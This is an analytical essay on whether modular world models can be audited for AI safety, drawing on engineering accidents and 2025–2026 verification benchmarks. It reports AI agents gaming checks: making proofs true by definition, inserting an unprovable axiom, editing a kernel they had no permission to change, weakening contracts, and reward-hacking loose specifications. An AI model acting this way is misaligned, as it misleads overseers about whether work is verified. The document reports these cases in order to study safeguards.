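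The composite's prediction depends on how it combines the two changes, which neither module specifies. If it subtracts both withdrawals, it shows the shortage, and a verifier can catch it. But if each module calculates and records the new level, both record 4. One figure overwrites the other, which database programmers call a lost update, and the composite shows 4 units remaining.

In a product of rules like PoE-World's, double counting could make the combined model assign the wrong figure a higher probability than either rule does alone. Fitting the weights would correct this only if the training data included enough hours when both modules took water.

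### One word with two meanings

NASA had lost Mars Climate Orbiter less than three months before the lander. The Mishap Investigation Board (1999) traced the loss to a file of thruster data. Ground software reported the thrusters' impulse in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds. A pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. The orbiter arrived about 57 kilometres above Mars instead of the planned 226, too low to survive.

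The unit error that led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter is a famous interface fault, but it wasn't a fault between correct modules. The written interface specification called for metric units, and the ground software didn't use them. A reviewer could have found the error by comparing that program with the specification, without looking at the navigation software.

The 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, is a better example. As Leveson recounts, the pilots meant to steer towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their approach chart labelled R. In the navigation computer, R called up a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. To get Rozo, a pilot had to type the full name. One of them typed R, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. The chart and the computer's database each used R consistently. Leveson lists other contributing factors, including a rushed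 descent and poor training.

A command can also have two meanings. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describe a planned test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, and the software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile in such cases. The better-placed missile was live. The pilot intended the command to fire the dummy, but the software implemented it as "fire whichever missile has the best position". Nobody involved in the test knew about the substitution.

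Checking units wouldn't have prevented either of these mistakes. Similarly, in a world model, one module might use "electricity demand" for the power customers want and another for the power they receive. Both quantities are in megawatts, and they are equal except during a shortage, when the model matters most.

### Behaviour that only the whole has

Suppose a chemical works has four tanks. One contractor's pipes carry liquid from tank 1 to tank 2 and from tank 3 to tank 4. A second contractor's pipes carry it from tank 2 to tank 3 and from tank 4 to tank 1. The safety question is whether a contaminant in tank 1 can reach tank 3. Each contractor truthfully answers that its own pipes don't allow this. But with both sets of pipes in place, the contaminant can flow from tank 1 to tank 2 and on to tank 3. The pipes form a ring, so a contaminant in any tank can reach all the others.

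Nobody forgot a pipe here, and the contractors agree about which tank is which. The danger belongs to neither set of pipes.

The arrangement comes from Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, who use arrows between four numbered points instead of pipes. Their theory, which Elie Adam developed in a doctoral thesis, explains what such cases have in common. Let S and S′ be two systems, S ∨ S′ the system that results from joining them, and φ a function that extracts what an observer sees of a system. Adam and Dahleh call φ a veil, because it hides the rest, and call the visible part the phenome. A veil sustains generative effects if, for some S and S′,

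φ(S ∨ S′) ≠ φ(S) ∨ φ(S′)

The left side is what the observer sees after the systems are joined, and the right side is what the observer would expect from combining the two separate views. For the tanks, φ is the answer to the safety question. Combining "no" with "no" gives "no", but the answer for the joined pipes is "yes".

Generative effects therefore depend on the observer as well as the system. Adam's thesis, *Systems, Generativity and Interactional Effects* (2017), compares them to a conjuring trick, which seems magical only because the audience can't see everything the magician does. If each contractor published a list of pipes instead of a single "no", an auditor could follow the pipes from tank to tank and find the danger. An observer who sees everything meets no generative effects, but seeing everything in a large world model would mean reading the whole model.

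The useful question is therefore how little each module has to reveal. Adam answers it exactly for systems that a table of numbers, or matrix, can describe. Suppose matrix A converts one module's actions into changes in some measured quantities, and B does the same for another module. Some combinations of actions leave every measurement unchanged, and an alarm that watches the measurements would miss them. The number of independent combinations of this kind is

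dim ker [A B] = dim ker A + dim ker B + dim (im A ∩ im B)

The first two terms count the combinations that each module can hide on its own. The last term measures the overlap between the changes that the two modules can produce.

For example, suppose a leak lowers a reservoir by 1 unit for each unit leaked, and a pump raises it by 1 unit for each unit pumped. Neither can act alone without changing the level, so the first two terms are zero. But both act on the level, so the overlap is 1, and there is one hidden combination: the pump exactly replaces what leaks out. To discover this, an auditor only needs to know which changes the leak and the pump can each cause, not how they work.

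A small addition to the interface can expose a whole class of interactions, which is encouraging for modular review. But the right addition depends on the question, and an interface that reveals hidden leaks may not help reviewers assess contamination. Adam's exact results also apply most directly to linear systems, and other systems must first be translated into linear form.

The theory has a deeper limit for world models, because it concerns only mechanisms that the modules contain and the interfaces conceal. The ring of pipes is in the composite, so someone who runs the composite can find it. But the warming of the reservoir and a drought that nobody modelled exist only in the real system. Neither module contains them, so lifting every veil would not reveal them.

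### Can mechanisms be changed one at a time?

A world model has to predict what would happen if an AI system took an action, and many actions change how something works. Dividing the model into modules suggests that an action can change one mechanism without changing the others. Philosophers of causation have debated whether this is generally true.

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition*, defended modularity, the idea that each equation in a correct causal model describes a distinct mechanism, and that one can interfere with any of these mechanisms without disturbing the rest. They also argued that modularity supports the causal Markov condition, which says that once a variable's direct causes are fixed, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects. The independence assumptions in PoE-World and OneLife are closely related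 to this condition.

Anyone who uses a causal model to choose actions seems to rely on some form of modularity. If changing the flow of water to a power station also changed the rule relating water to electricity, the old rule would be useless for predicting the effect of the change.

Nancy Cartwright's reply, *Against Modularity, the Causal Markov Condition, and Any Link Between the Two* (2002), includes the example of a carburettor, which mixes fuel and air in an engine. Several equations describe how it works, and the numbers in more than one depend on the shape of the same chamber. Reshaping the chamber to change one equation changes others too.

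Raising a dam's wall lets the reservoir store more water, but it also changes the area exposed to evaporation, the pressure at the intake and the temperature of deep water. If four modules each contain their own numbers for these effects, all correct for the current wall, an AI planner that simulates a higher wall might update the storage module and leave the other three with values for the old wall.

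In another of Cartwright's examples, a factory's process produces a useful chemical and a pollutant together 80% of the time, and neither the rest of the time. A model that samples the two results independently, given that the process is running, would predict the chemical without the pollutant on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of runs, though this never happens. A planner using the model might recommend repeating the process until it produces the chemical alone.

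A defender of the Markov condition can answer that the model is too coarse. Perhaps some finer detail determines whether a run succeeds, and once the model includes it, the correlation no longer needs explaining. Or perhaps the modeller wrongly split one mechanism with two products into two mechanisms. Either answer could save the condition, but neither helps an auditor who has only the coarse model. The auditor needs to know whether these modules can change separately under these actions, and reading them one at a time doesn't settle that. Engineers can sometimes ensure that parts of a system change separately, for instance by giving two machines separate power supplies, but nobody can do this for a river and its climate.

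### Leveson's case that safety belongs to systems

Leveson concludes from accidents like the loss of the Mars lander that "safety is a system property, not a component property". Leveson distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from those in which components interact dangerously while each meets its own requirements. Making components more reliable can prevent only the first kind.

The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The accident shows how separate decisions can combine to cause a disaster. The ramp at Zeebrugge couldn't reach the ferry's upper car deck at high spring tides, so the crew filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. The first officer had left the deck before departure, as was common, to keep to the schedule. The sailor who should have closed the bow doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain couldn't see the doors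 and had no indicator light for them. The car deck had no dividing walls, which would have obstructed the cars, so water ran to one side as the ship turned.

The open doors weren't enough to cause the disaster. A sister ship had once crossed safely from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open. Speed and shallow water also contributed. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the crew each made decisions that seemed reasonable to them, without knowing how those decisions affected one another.

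Assume-guarantee reasoning can prove that a whole model is safe by checking its modules and wiring. Inspecting components can therefore contribute a great deal, and Leveson's slogan is too strong if taken literally. But the proof works only if the contracts specify the right requirements, and inspecting a component doesn't show what the system needs from it. The lander's software, for example, met a requirement that was wrong for the lander. To find the right requirements, someone has to start from the possible disaster and work back to what each module must guarantee.

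Ledinot similarly judges that in connected physical systems, interactions overlooked during design are now as great a concern as component failures. This is expert opinion, and Leveson's cases are accidents chosen to illustrate a theory. The accidents prove that such interactions can be deadly, but they can't show how common the interactions are.

### How many faults lie at interfaces?

Most counts of interface faults in software come from programs that are several decades old. Basili and Perricone (1984), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, examined errors recorded during the development of a satellite-planning program of about 90,000 lines, mostly in Fortran. They classified 39% as interface errors, the largest category. Their broad definition covered any error associated with something outside a module that the module used.

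Perry and Evangelist studied a large real-time system in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (1985) and a 1987 update. About two-thirds of the faults they examined involved interfaces. Their categories include misunderstandings about what another module does, failures to handle its errors, and changes to one module that programmers didn't coordinate with other modules.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, examined 387 errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Interface faults made up about a third of Voyager's errors and about a fifth of Galileo's. Most of the rest were functional faults, in which the software did the wrong thing. Misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft were one of the two main sources of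 safety-related errors, and they usually arose between development teams.

These figures, from about a fifth to two-thirds, are too high to ignore, but none of them measures how many faults would escape module review. Calling another module with arguments in the wrong order counts as an interface fault, for example, but a reviewer with a good description of that module could spot it. Basili and Perricone also found that programmers could correct 89% of errors by changing a single module, though a reviewer who sees only that module may be unable to detect the error.

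Lutz's data come from integration and system testing, after programmers had already removed many faults inside modules, which would raise the share found at interfaces. Modern compilers also reject some mistakes that an old Fortran compiler would have accepted. All the studies leave out undiscovered faults, and all concern programs, where one module affects another mostly through calls and shared data that someone wrote down. Physical systems have many more ways to interact, so the share of interface faults could be higher for world models, but no one has measured it.

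### What explicit wiring makes visible

A defender of modular models can accept all these cases and still argue that modules make the problem easier. In one undivided program, a connection between water and electricity might be anywhere in the code. In a modular model, it is an explicit link between two modules, with a contract at each end, and someone can be responsible for reviewing it.

Many of the faults above then become easy to prevent. If every interface declares its units, a program can reject a line that joins pound-force seconds to newton-seconds. If only the reservoir module can change the water level, the station and the farm must send it requests, and it can refuse the second request. A shared dictionary could require "demand" to mean the same thing in every module.

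Even missing connections become easier to notice. Twenty modules have 20 × 19 = 380 possible one-way connections. A team could put them in a grid and ask whether each empty square should be empty. A physicist checking the square for the power station's effect on the reservoir's temperature might well remember that power stations release heat. A single long program has no comparable list of missing connections to review.

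Reviewers can also concentrate on the connections between modules. Szefer, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Practical and Scalable Security Verification of Secure Architectures*, do this for computer systems designed to protect data in the cloud. They argue that the interactions between components are the most important to verify, and they ignore a server's internal workings when checking its messages to the outside. This keeps each check small enough for a program to explore every case. But they warn that proving two verified mechanisms remain secure when combined is very difficult, and they leave that problem open.

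People who control the real system as well as the model can remove interactions instead of just describing them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and flight phases and limited how controllers hand aircraft from one to the next. Ample distance between aircraft gives controllers time to correct mistakes. A world model of such a system can have simple connections between its modules because the parts of the system itself are simply connected.

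The strongest part of the reply is that caution survives composition, even though many other properties don't. An author who isn't sure how a module behaves can describe it as a set of possibilities. Adam and Dahleh build on an approach from the engineer Jan Willems, in which a model is the set of outcomes it allows. Joining two models means keeping the outcomes that both allow, so if each set contains what really happens, the joined set does too.

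This works surprisingly well for the shared drought. If the modellers assume nothing about how the two supplies fail together, the chance that both fail on a given day could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, and the verifier has to use 1%. If the hospital's specification allows only 0.1%, the proof fails, and the hospital learns that it needs a generator or a water tank, even if nobody thought of drought.

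### What the diagram still leaves out

Assuming the worst about how the failures coincide protects the hospital only if each supply fails on no more than 1% of days. An unprecedented drought would raise both failure rates at once.

A set of possibilities also has to include every outcome that can occur. Suppose the station produces full power with cool water and reduced power with warm water. A model that leaves out temperature is vaguer, but it can still be sound if it says that a station with plenty of water might produce either full or reduced power. As with the silt in the reservoir, the danger is that the model's author never thought about warm water and so lists full power as the only possibility.

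The grid of connections has rows only for existing modules, so it can't show that a drought module is missing. It has a temperature column only if someone has already decided that temperature matters. The grid also shows only pairs of modules, but the ferry capsized because of several conditions together. Twenty modules form 1,140 possible groups of three and more than a million groups of all sizes, so nobody could examine every group by hand.

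Someone can find a missing line only by starting from outside the diagram, for instance by measuring the real reservoir or asking what could make the station lose its cooling.

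## How well do people and programs find faults in modules and in the joins between them?

Programs have become good at finding contracts that don't fit together. In 2025, leading language models could rarely write contracts that fit across even a few pieces of code, but in 2026 teams of AI agents wrote such contracts for programs with hundreds of pieces. There is less evidence about people, and much of it consists of oversights that project teams reported in their own work.

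Most of the measurements come from software, so they are indirect evidence about world models. A program's text determines what the program does, and a verifier can check that text against a contract. A world model can pass the same check and still be wrong about the reservoir it models. These tests mostly measure how well reviewers notice inconsistencies within a formal description.

In this software, a module is usually a function, a short piece of code that other code can call. The calling code must satisfy the function's assumption and can then rely on its guarantee, as the wiring check requires.

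### The 2025 baseline

In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced DafnyCOMP, which tests whether language models can write contracts that fit together in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each task, they chained two to five functions, so that each function's output became the next one's input, and confirmed that the verifier accepted the program, which guaranteed that the task had at least one solution. Then they deleted all the contracts and asked a language model to restore them.

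Language models satisfied the verifier more than 58% of the time on earlier tests with single functions. The best of 13 models solved only 7% of the programs in DafnyCOMP within eight tries, and most solved fewer than 2%. The version of *Local Success Does Not Compose* for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, reports a lower best result on chains, 2%, with most models below 1%. It also adds 100 programs whose functions connect in more complicated patterns, though still without loops, and the models did no better on these.

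Multiplying the functions' separate chances of passing doesn't explain a drop this large. The programs in the first version averaged 3.2 functions, so if each function had an independent 58% chance of passing, about 17% of the programs would pass. The functions were also harder than those in the earlier tests, so some of the remaining gap may not come from the joins.

Xu and colleagues examined 900 failures and named three types:

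- **Specification fragility (39%).** A contract that suits a function on its own is too weak or too strict for its neighbours. One function added up the digits of a number, and its contract failed to mention that the result is never negative. The next function assumed exactly that. Both functions were correct, but the verifier rejected the program.
- **Implementation–proof misalignment (22%).** The annotations contradict the code or make no sense. One of them asserted that 0 is at least 1.
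- **Reasoning instability (14%).** The model loses track of an argument that has to hold step after step. For example, it writes a statement that is true when a loop begins but that the loop doesn't preserve.

The remaining 25% were syntax errors, timeouts and other problems. Only specification fragility is clearly a fault between modules, since the other two types can occur inside a single function.

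Xu and colleagues concluded that the failures came from the design of current language models, and that more attempts wouldn't help. The way they built the benchmark gives some reason to doubt this. They had Claude 4 Sonnet translate 1,200 chained programs into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections based on the verifier's error messages, and it produced a verified program 47% of the time. The same model solved only 3% of the test programs in eight tries. The tasks differ, because when translating, the model also wrote the code and could choose code that was easy to verify. Still, a model seems to do far better when it gets error messages explaining why the verifier rejected its contracts than when it has to guess.

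### Agents that can run the checker

The main systems of 2026 let the AI see the verifier's response. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 43 software projects, each with code spread over several modules. It fixed the interfaces in advance, along with 2,705 specifications of what the code must do. An agent had 90 minutes to write the code for a project and prove in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that the code met every specification. It could run the checker any number of times.

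The best agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting. It met 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for the proofs. Both models are now out of date, and current ones would probably do better.

The 27 complete projects are far more than the success rate on single specifications would suggest. An average project has about 63 specifications, and if each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, an agent would complete such a project about once in 5,000 attempts. The failures must therefore be concentrated in a few projects, so these results don't show that AI handles the parts but fails at the whole. In one of those projects, a program that validates security certificates, the best attempt met 112 of 119 specifications,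 and every other attempt failed those seven and at least one more.

Ye and colleagues also found that mentioning another module made little difference to how hard a specification was. Specifications failed more often if they relied on definitions supplied with the project (by 15 percentage points) or called the same function repeatedly (by 12 points). Long chains of reasoning were harder too. The other attempts succeeded about 84% of the time when the best agent's own proof needed no intermediate results, but only about half the time when it needed a chain of four or more.

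The pattern is especially clear in a small project that models a piggy bank on a blockchain, where every agent proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. The 17 each concern a single action, such as an attempt by someone other than the owner to smash the piggy bank, while the six concern every state the system could reach, or its whole history. Safety specifications for world models are usually like these six. For example, "cooling never falls below 80%" has to hold in every reachable state.

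A checker can also accept a proof that shows very little about the code that runs. While Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark, an agent was asked to write a function that finds the route with the lowest total weight through a network. It defined the function as whatever answer the specification called for, which made the proofs true by definition, and attached a real route-finding algorithm to run in its place. Tests on 20,440 generated networks showed no difference from the reference code. The grader now rejects this trick, but only because someone discovered it.

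### One agent for every function

An auditor would like mismatched contracts repaired as well as detected. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns one AI agent to each function of a C program, and only that agent can change the function's contract. All the agents start at once. Each agent guesses the contracts of the functions that its own function calls, writes a contract for its own function, and runs a verifier. When another agent publishes a contract that conflicts with a guess, the agents involved revise their contracts.

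Lin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict. Suppose the power-station module calls the reservoir module:

- The reservoir guarantees only that it will supply some water, but the station needs 80% of normal. The station's agent asks for a stronger guarantee.
- The reservoir assumes 90% of normal electricity, although 80% would be enough. The station's agent asks for a weaker assumption.
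- The station can't promise 80% of normal electricity without a reliable fuel supply. Its agent adds fuel to the station's own assumptions, and every module that relies on the station now has to make sure that it gets fuel.

One revision can trigger others in both directions. For instance, the reservoir's agent may need a stronger assumption to prove a stronger guarantee, and the station then has to meet that assumption. Each agent has a limited number of rounds, so the process stops even if some conflicts remain.

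The largest test was a program that reads the digital certificates used to prove identity online. It has 210 functions, 20,423 lines of code and chains of calls up to 16 functions deep. With Claude Opus 4.5, VERDICT took under six hours on average to satisfy all of the verifier's checks for runtime errors, such as dividing by zero or using invalid memory. An earlier tool called PREGUSS, which works upwards from the functions that call no others, satisfied 58% of the checks in about 70 hours. Experts had previously needed months to verify the program by hand. Lin and colleagues call VERDICT's result near-complete. About 9% of the other statements the verifier had to check, such as guarantees and conditions on loops, remained unproved.

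In another test, agents couldn't ask for changes to the functions they call. On two excerpts from the certificate program, with chains of 8 and 10 calls, the verifier could then prove only 81% of these other statements, down from 99.7%. The share hardly changed on four programs with shorter chains. So reviewing one module at a time, without ever reopening a finished contract, may work well for a shallow model but badly for a deep one.

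VERDICT's success is narrow, because a certificate reader that never crashes could still accept a forged certificate. World models raise a further problem, because the agents write contracts by reading the code and adjust them until they fit it. This is reasonable for a program, where the code is what will run. In a world model, the agents could make every contract fit the code without knowing about the silt in the real reservoir.

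### Let the final theorem check the joins

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory, files and devices). The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. AI agents helped write the proof over 102 days in Rocq, a language whose checker examines every step.

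Every function has its own contract and proof. A function's proof can assume the contracts of the functions it calls, and a separate linking file later replaces each assumption with a theorem about the called function. Together, the linked proofs establish a single theorem about what can appear on the screen. For example, if the user types a command to display "hello world", the system may display only those words or one of a few permitted error messages.

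The contracts of individual functions aren't part of this theorem's statement. They are only steps in its proof, so Rocq rejects the proof if two of them conflict. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could therefore audit these contracts less carefully, and they didn't need to read the proofs.

One of the bugs they found involved a function that the kernel calls when a program opens a file, to look the file up by number. The obvious contract guarantees that the number belongs to an existing file. But another program might delete the file at the same moment and reuse its number, so the function could return the wrong file. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used a stricter contract, which requires a proof for every caller that nobody can delete the file in the meantime. The proof failed for one caller because of a real bug that could crash the kernel. A reviewer who read only the lookup function would have had no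 reason to object to it.

This differs from module review as its advocates usually describe it. People read the final theorem and the description of the hardware, and a program checks everything in between. If this worked for world models, it would spare people most of the reading. But it needs a final theorem that is short enough to understand and strong enough to expose the faults that matter. The xv6 theorem doesn't require the system to display anything, and it doesn't cover whether one program can spy on another, so a contract that was wrong only in those respects could pass.

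Kaashoek and Zeldovich found faults in the hardware description, the part of the project most like a world model, in two ways. First, when a proof wouldn't go through, they traced the problem to an error in the official model of the RISC-V processor. The model allowed one processor core to restore a memory entry that another had just deleted, and its developers agreed that this was a real fault. Second, they ran short test programs on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and proved that the model allowed every result they observed. This tests whether the model is a sound overapproximation, at least for those programs.

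Failed proofs reveal the errors that blocked them. But if a world model wrongly leaves out a danger, such as the warming of the reservoir, the proof becomes easier and nobody has a reason to look for the error.

### Judging a module by what its neighbours need

Most software has no formal contracts, so a reviewer has to work out what each function is for. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *FM-AGENT* that it is better to do this by reading the code that calls the function than by reading the function itself.

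One of their examples comes from a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. One of its functions checks whether a word is a keyword of the C language. To save time, it rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 letters or symbols, so it wrongly rejects "nullptr". When an AI system wrote a contract from the function's code alone, the contract included the same 16 characters, and the function fully satisfied it. When the contract was instead based on what the calling code needed, it required the function to recognise every keyword, which exposed the bug.

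FM-Agent writes such contracts in ordinary language for every function in a system, working from the top down. It then has a language model follow the code a block at a time and check whether the result meets the contract. If it doesn't, FM-Agent tries up to ten times to write a test that triggers the suspected bug, and it reports only bugs it can trigger.

Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four AI-written systems, including an operating system and a database, totaling 277,000 lines of code. In about two days it found 522 new bugs. Developers had already tested at least three of the four systems. One of these, a machine-learning framework, had been checked with 411 tests, comparisons with an established framework, and code review by several AI agents, and FM-Agent still found 141 bugs in it.

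On the compiler, FM-Agent found 339 bugs, while a simpler version found 57. The simpler version wrote contracts from each function's own code and asked a language model directly whether the code met them. Because it differed from FM-Agent in both ways, the comparison doesn't show how much the callers contributed. Nobody knows the total number of bugs, so we can't tell what share either version found. Ding and colleagues don't claim that code without reported bugs is correct.

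The idea should partly carry over to world models. If the station module includes the effect of water temperature, a reviewer who starts from the station's needs will ask why the reservoir module doesn't supply a temperature. If neither module includes temperature, reading both won't reveal the omission. The last step carries over less well. FM-Agent confirmed bugs in the compiler by running the same program through an established compiler and comparing the results, but there is no comparable reference for how a reservoir behaves in an unprecedented drought.

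### What human reviewers missed

Researchers could measure how well people review modules by planting known faults inside and between them and counting how many each reviewer finds. None of the projects above did this, but they include several cases in which people carefully reviewed formal material and a later check found something they had missed.

Ye and colleagues reviewed every definition and specification in the Vero benchmark by hand, spending several hours to a few days on each project. They also let agents submit formal proofs that the benchmark was wrong. An agent could prove that the reference code broke a specification, that no code could satisfy a specification, or that a group of specifications contradicted one another even though code could satisfy each one separately. These proofs revealed several errors that the human reviewers missed.

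Contradictory groups of specifications are especially relevant to module review, because someone who reads the specifications one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. But this kind of audit, like a wiring check, can't establish whether a specification says what its author intended. Ye and colleagues point out this limit of the audit and still rely on people to check intent.

Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an AI agent to confirm that all the remaining work was finished. The agent replied that one task remained. A theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the computer restarted every time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about the files a user had saved. An AI-written design document had already mentioned the problem in a long list, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read the whole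 document because most of it was irrelevant detail.

Two experts in operating systems, reviewing their own project, missed a fault that was written down in front of them. Rocq couldn't have flagged it, since the theorem was valid given its assumption. The case suggests that people reviewing an AI's work can miss faults because there is so much to read, even when no single item is hard to understand. It is only one case, and it is known because the authors chose to report it.

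Automatic safeguards caught other problems in the same project. One agent couldn't prove a claim about creating files, so it added the missing step as an axiom, which a proof checker accepts without proof. A program that listed the theorem's axioms after every change exposed this. In another attempt, the agent altered the kernel itself to make the proof work, and the authors noticed because it had no permission to change the official copy. In both cases the claim was unprovable because of a kernel bug that the agent hadn't spotted.

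Weak specifications can go unnoticed until something exploits them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The success rate rose from 2% to 58%, but some of the gain came from programs that satisfied the specification without doing the intended task. Some specifications were evidently too loose, and training was effective at finding the gaps. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again with a revised method, and the rate rose from 10% to 31%.

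### Does dividing the work help?

Dividing the work often helps programs. Tan also built a system that splits a hard proof into smaller goals, works on them separately, and uses the checker's messages to repair failed attempts. On a pilot set of problems, it raised the success rate of the same language model from 46% to 69%. It also solved 7 of 42 problems from another set that had previously gone unsolved. Its results on a full-sized cryptography project were still weak.

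Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that it mattered where they drew the boundaries. At first they kept each function's contract and proof in one file. Agents sometimes changed a contract to make its proof easier, and occasionally the changed contract guaranteed nothing useful. Putting contracts and proofs in separate files made it clear to the agents which files they weren't supposed to change. The agents were also poor at choosing divisions themselves. They described the file system in terms of raw blocks on the disk, and their contracts became so long and fragile that the work stalled. Once Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them use concepts such as files and directories, the agents could finish.

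The concepts that made the system easier for people to understand also helped the agents, which is encouraging for people who want readable world models. However, someone still had to supply those concepts.

Adding reviewers also helped. One agent spent about two days revising a flawed design for part of the kernel without success. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked for a review from a second agent, which found several deep problems. A third found problems that the second had missed. The design went back and forth about ten times in a few hours, and each round turned up something new. The first agent then finished the task in about two hours.

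This shows that review by several agents can be cheap and productive. It also shows how little one reviewer's approval is worth, since the second reviewer's list was incomplete and so were the lists after it. (More reviewers help less if they share the author's blind spots.)

None of this shows whether dividing a model into modules helps people find faults. It may well help them find faults inside a module, since they have less to keep in mind, but it could also hide faults between modules. An experiment would have to count the two kinds of fault separately.

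### What ARIA wants to build

Human review is one of the research areas of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In its original call for proposals, ARIA sought interfaces that would help experts develop and refine world models and specifications in their own fields. By May 2026 the aims had grown. Ammann wants people and AI to write models together, moving between informal descriptions, diagrams and formal text. Other tools would help people state requirements that are known only tacitly or divided among several people.

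Two of the aims address the failures described above. Auditing tools would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so they don't have to find them by reading. For xv6, such a tool might have shown a user saving a file, losing power, and restarting with the original disk. Oversight tools would direct people's attention to the decisions that most need it and record where each decision came from. Ammann's standard for success is that a small team can reliably steer and audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents.

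A further aim is to compare observations with the world model while the AI system is running, and to report anything that doesn't fit.

The software company HASH leads this work. It says it is studying how people and AI agents write and audit formal models together, and that it has been testing tools with industrial firms. These statements describe aims and activities, but judging the tools would require knowing how many faults reviewers find with and without them.

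### The arithmetic of attention

Even excellent reviewers have limited time, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of modules. A world model with 200 modules has 19,900 pairs of modules and 1,313,400 groups of three.

The table shows how much work it would take to examine each item once. The figures for a person are based on ten minutes per item and 1,700 working hours a year. Those for a program are based on about 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per item, which is the average FM-Agent used per function.

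| What to examine | Number | One person | A program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 200 | 33 hours | 80 million tokens |
| Pairs joined by the wiring, at five connections per module | 500 | 83 hours | 200 million tokens |
| All pairs | 19,900 | about 2 years | 8 billion tokens |
| All groups of three | 1,313,400 | about 130 years | 525 billion tokens |

These figures are rough, since ten minutes is surely too short for a whole module and may be too long for a pair with nothing in common, but they show that people and programs have different limits. A team of ten could examine every pair in a few months, but no team could examine every group of three. At FM-Agent's speed, a program would need about five days for the pairs and about ten months for the groups of three, and it could go faster with more computers.

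The usual answer is that most pairs of modules don't interact. If each module connects to five others, only 500 pairs are connected, and one person could examine them in about two weeks. Checking only these pairs makes modular review practical, and the software results suggest that programs can do much of the checking.

But the saving depends on the other 19,400 pairs having no connection in reality. That assumption is often safe for software. In a world model, however, a line may be missing only because nobody thought of it. If one in a thousand of the missing lines should be there, the model lacks about 19 real connections, and a reviewer who examines only the existing lines will see none of them.

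One person could take a quick look at all 19,400 absent pairs in about a month, at thirty seconds each. A study with planted faults could measure how often people would still notice a missing connection on the ten-thousandth pair.

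## Does the remedy survive an AI author that generalises badly?

The remedy survives only partly. Module review still catches ordinary mistakes by an AI author whose judgement fails in new situations. It works worst when the author leaves the same important thing out of every module, because then no module looks wrong when compared with the others. A planner that searches the finished model for good plans also tends to pick the ones that the omission makes look better than they are.

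### Skill can carry over when judgement doesn't

Suppose a company trains an AI to write world models by rewarding modules that experts approve. The experts like accurate equations and dislike clutter. The reservoirs in the training examples all stay cool, so the experts approve modules that leave out temperature. A later summer is hotter than any on record. The AI is as skilled at modelling as before, and its equations for evaporation may still be right because the physics hasn't changed, but its choice to leave out temperature is now a serious mistake.

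Dalrymple and colleagues write that an AI system may fail to take on a goal in the intended way even if its developers specified the goal correctly, and they cite experiments in which this happened. It is still a conjecture that AI authors of world models have this weakness. There is a hint of it in the project to verify the xv6 kernel, where the agents could prove hard theorems but chose poor concepts for describing the file system. People noticed that mistake because it stalled the work, but they might not notice if an AI left temperature out of a world model, since that wouldn't stall anything.

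Testing the model's predictions in ordinary years won't reveal the problem either. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting well from representing what safety depends on. A driving model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer also needs to know how the danger changes as visibility worsens or a sensor degrades, and when the car is outside the conditions it was tested in. Zou writes that such assumptions and limits often stay outside the model. A module's contract can include them, but only the ones its author thought of.

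### Whoever divides the world decides what reviewers see

An AI could divide the same river valley in at least two ways. It could write one module for each site, such as the reservoir, the power station and the farm, or one for each thing that moves between the sites, such as water, electricity and heat. An expert who reviews a heat module will want to know where the power station's waste heat goes, but reviewers of the site modules don't have to ask. An AI that underrates heat will probably divide the valley by site, and the reviewers will then work within that division.

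The author also decides which quantities appear on the interfaces. If the reservoir module outputs only a flow of water, a hydrologist can check and approve that flow. A program can confirm that a coarse module matches a detailed one, but the author chose what the coarse module keeps. The wiring check and the small-gain test also take the division into modules as given.

Dalrymple and colleagues point to techniques that automatically infer how to split a system into components, along with the contracts between them. This could save a lot of verification work, but it would also automate the decision that reviewers are least able to question afterwards.

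People could instead settle the list of modules and quantities before the AI writes any equations. The list would be far shorter than the model, so many people could read it. This would protect against an AI's poor judgement wherever people's judgement is better, which is likely for power stations but less certain for situations nobody has seen.

### One author, many modules

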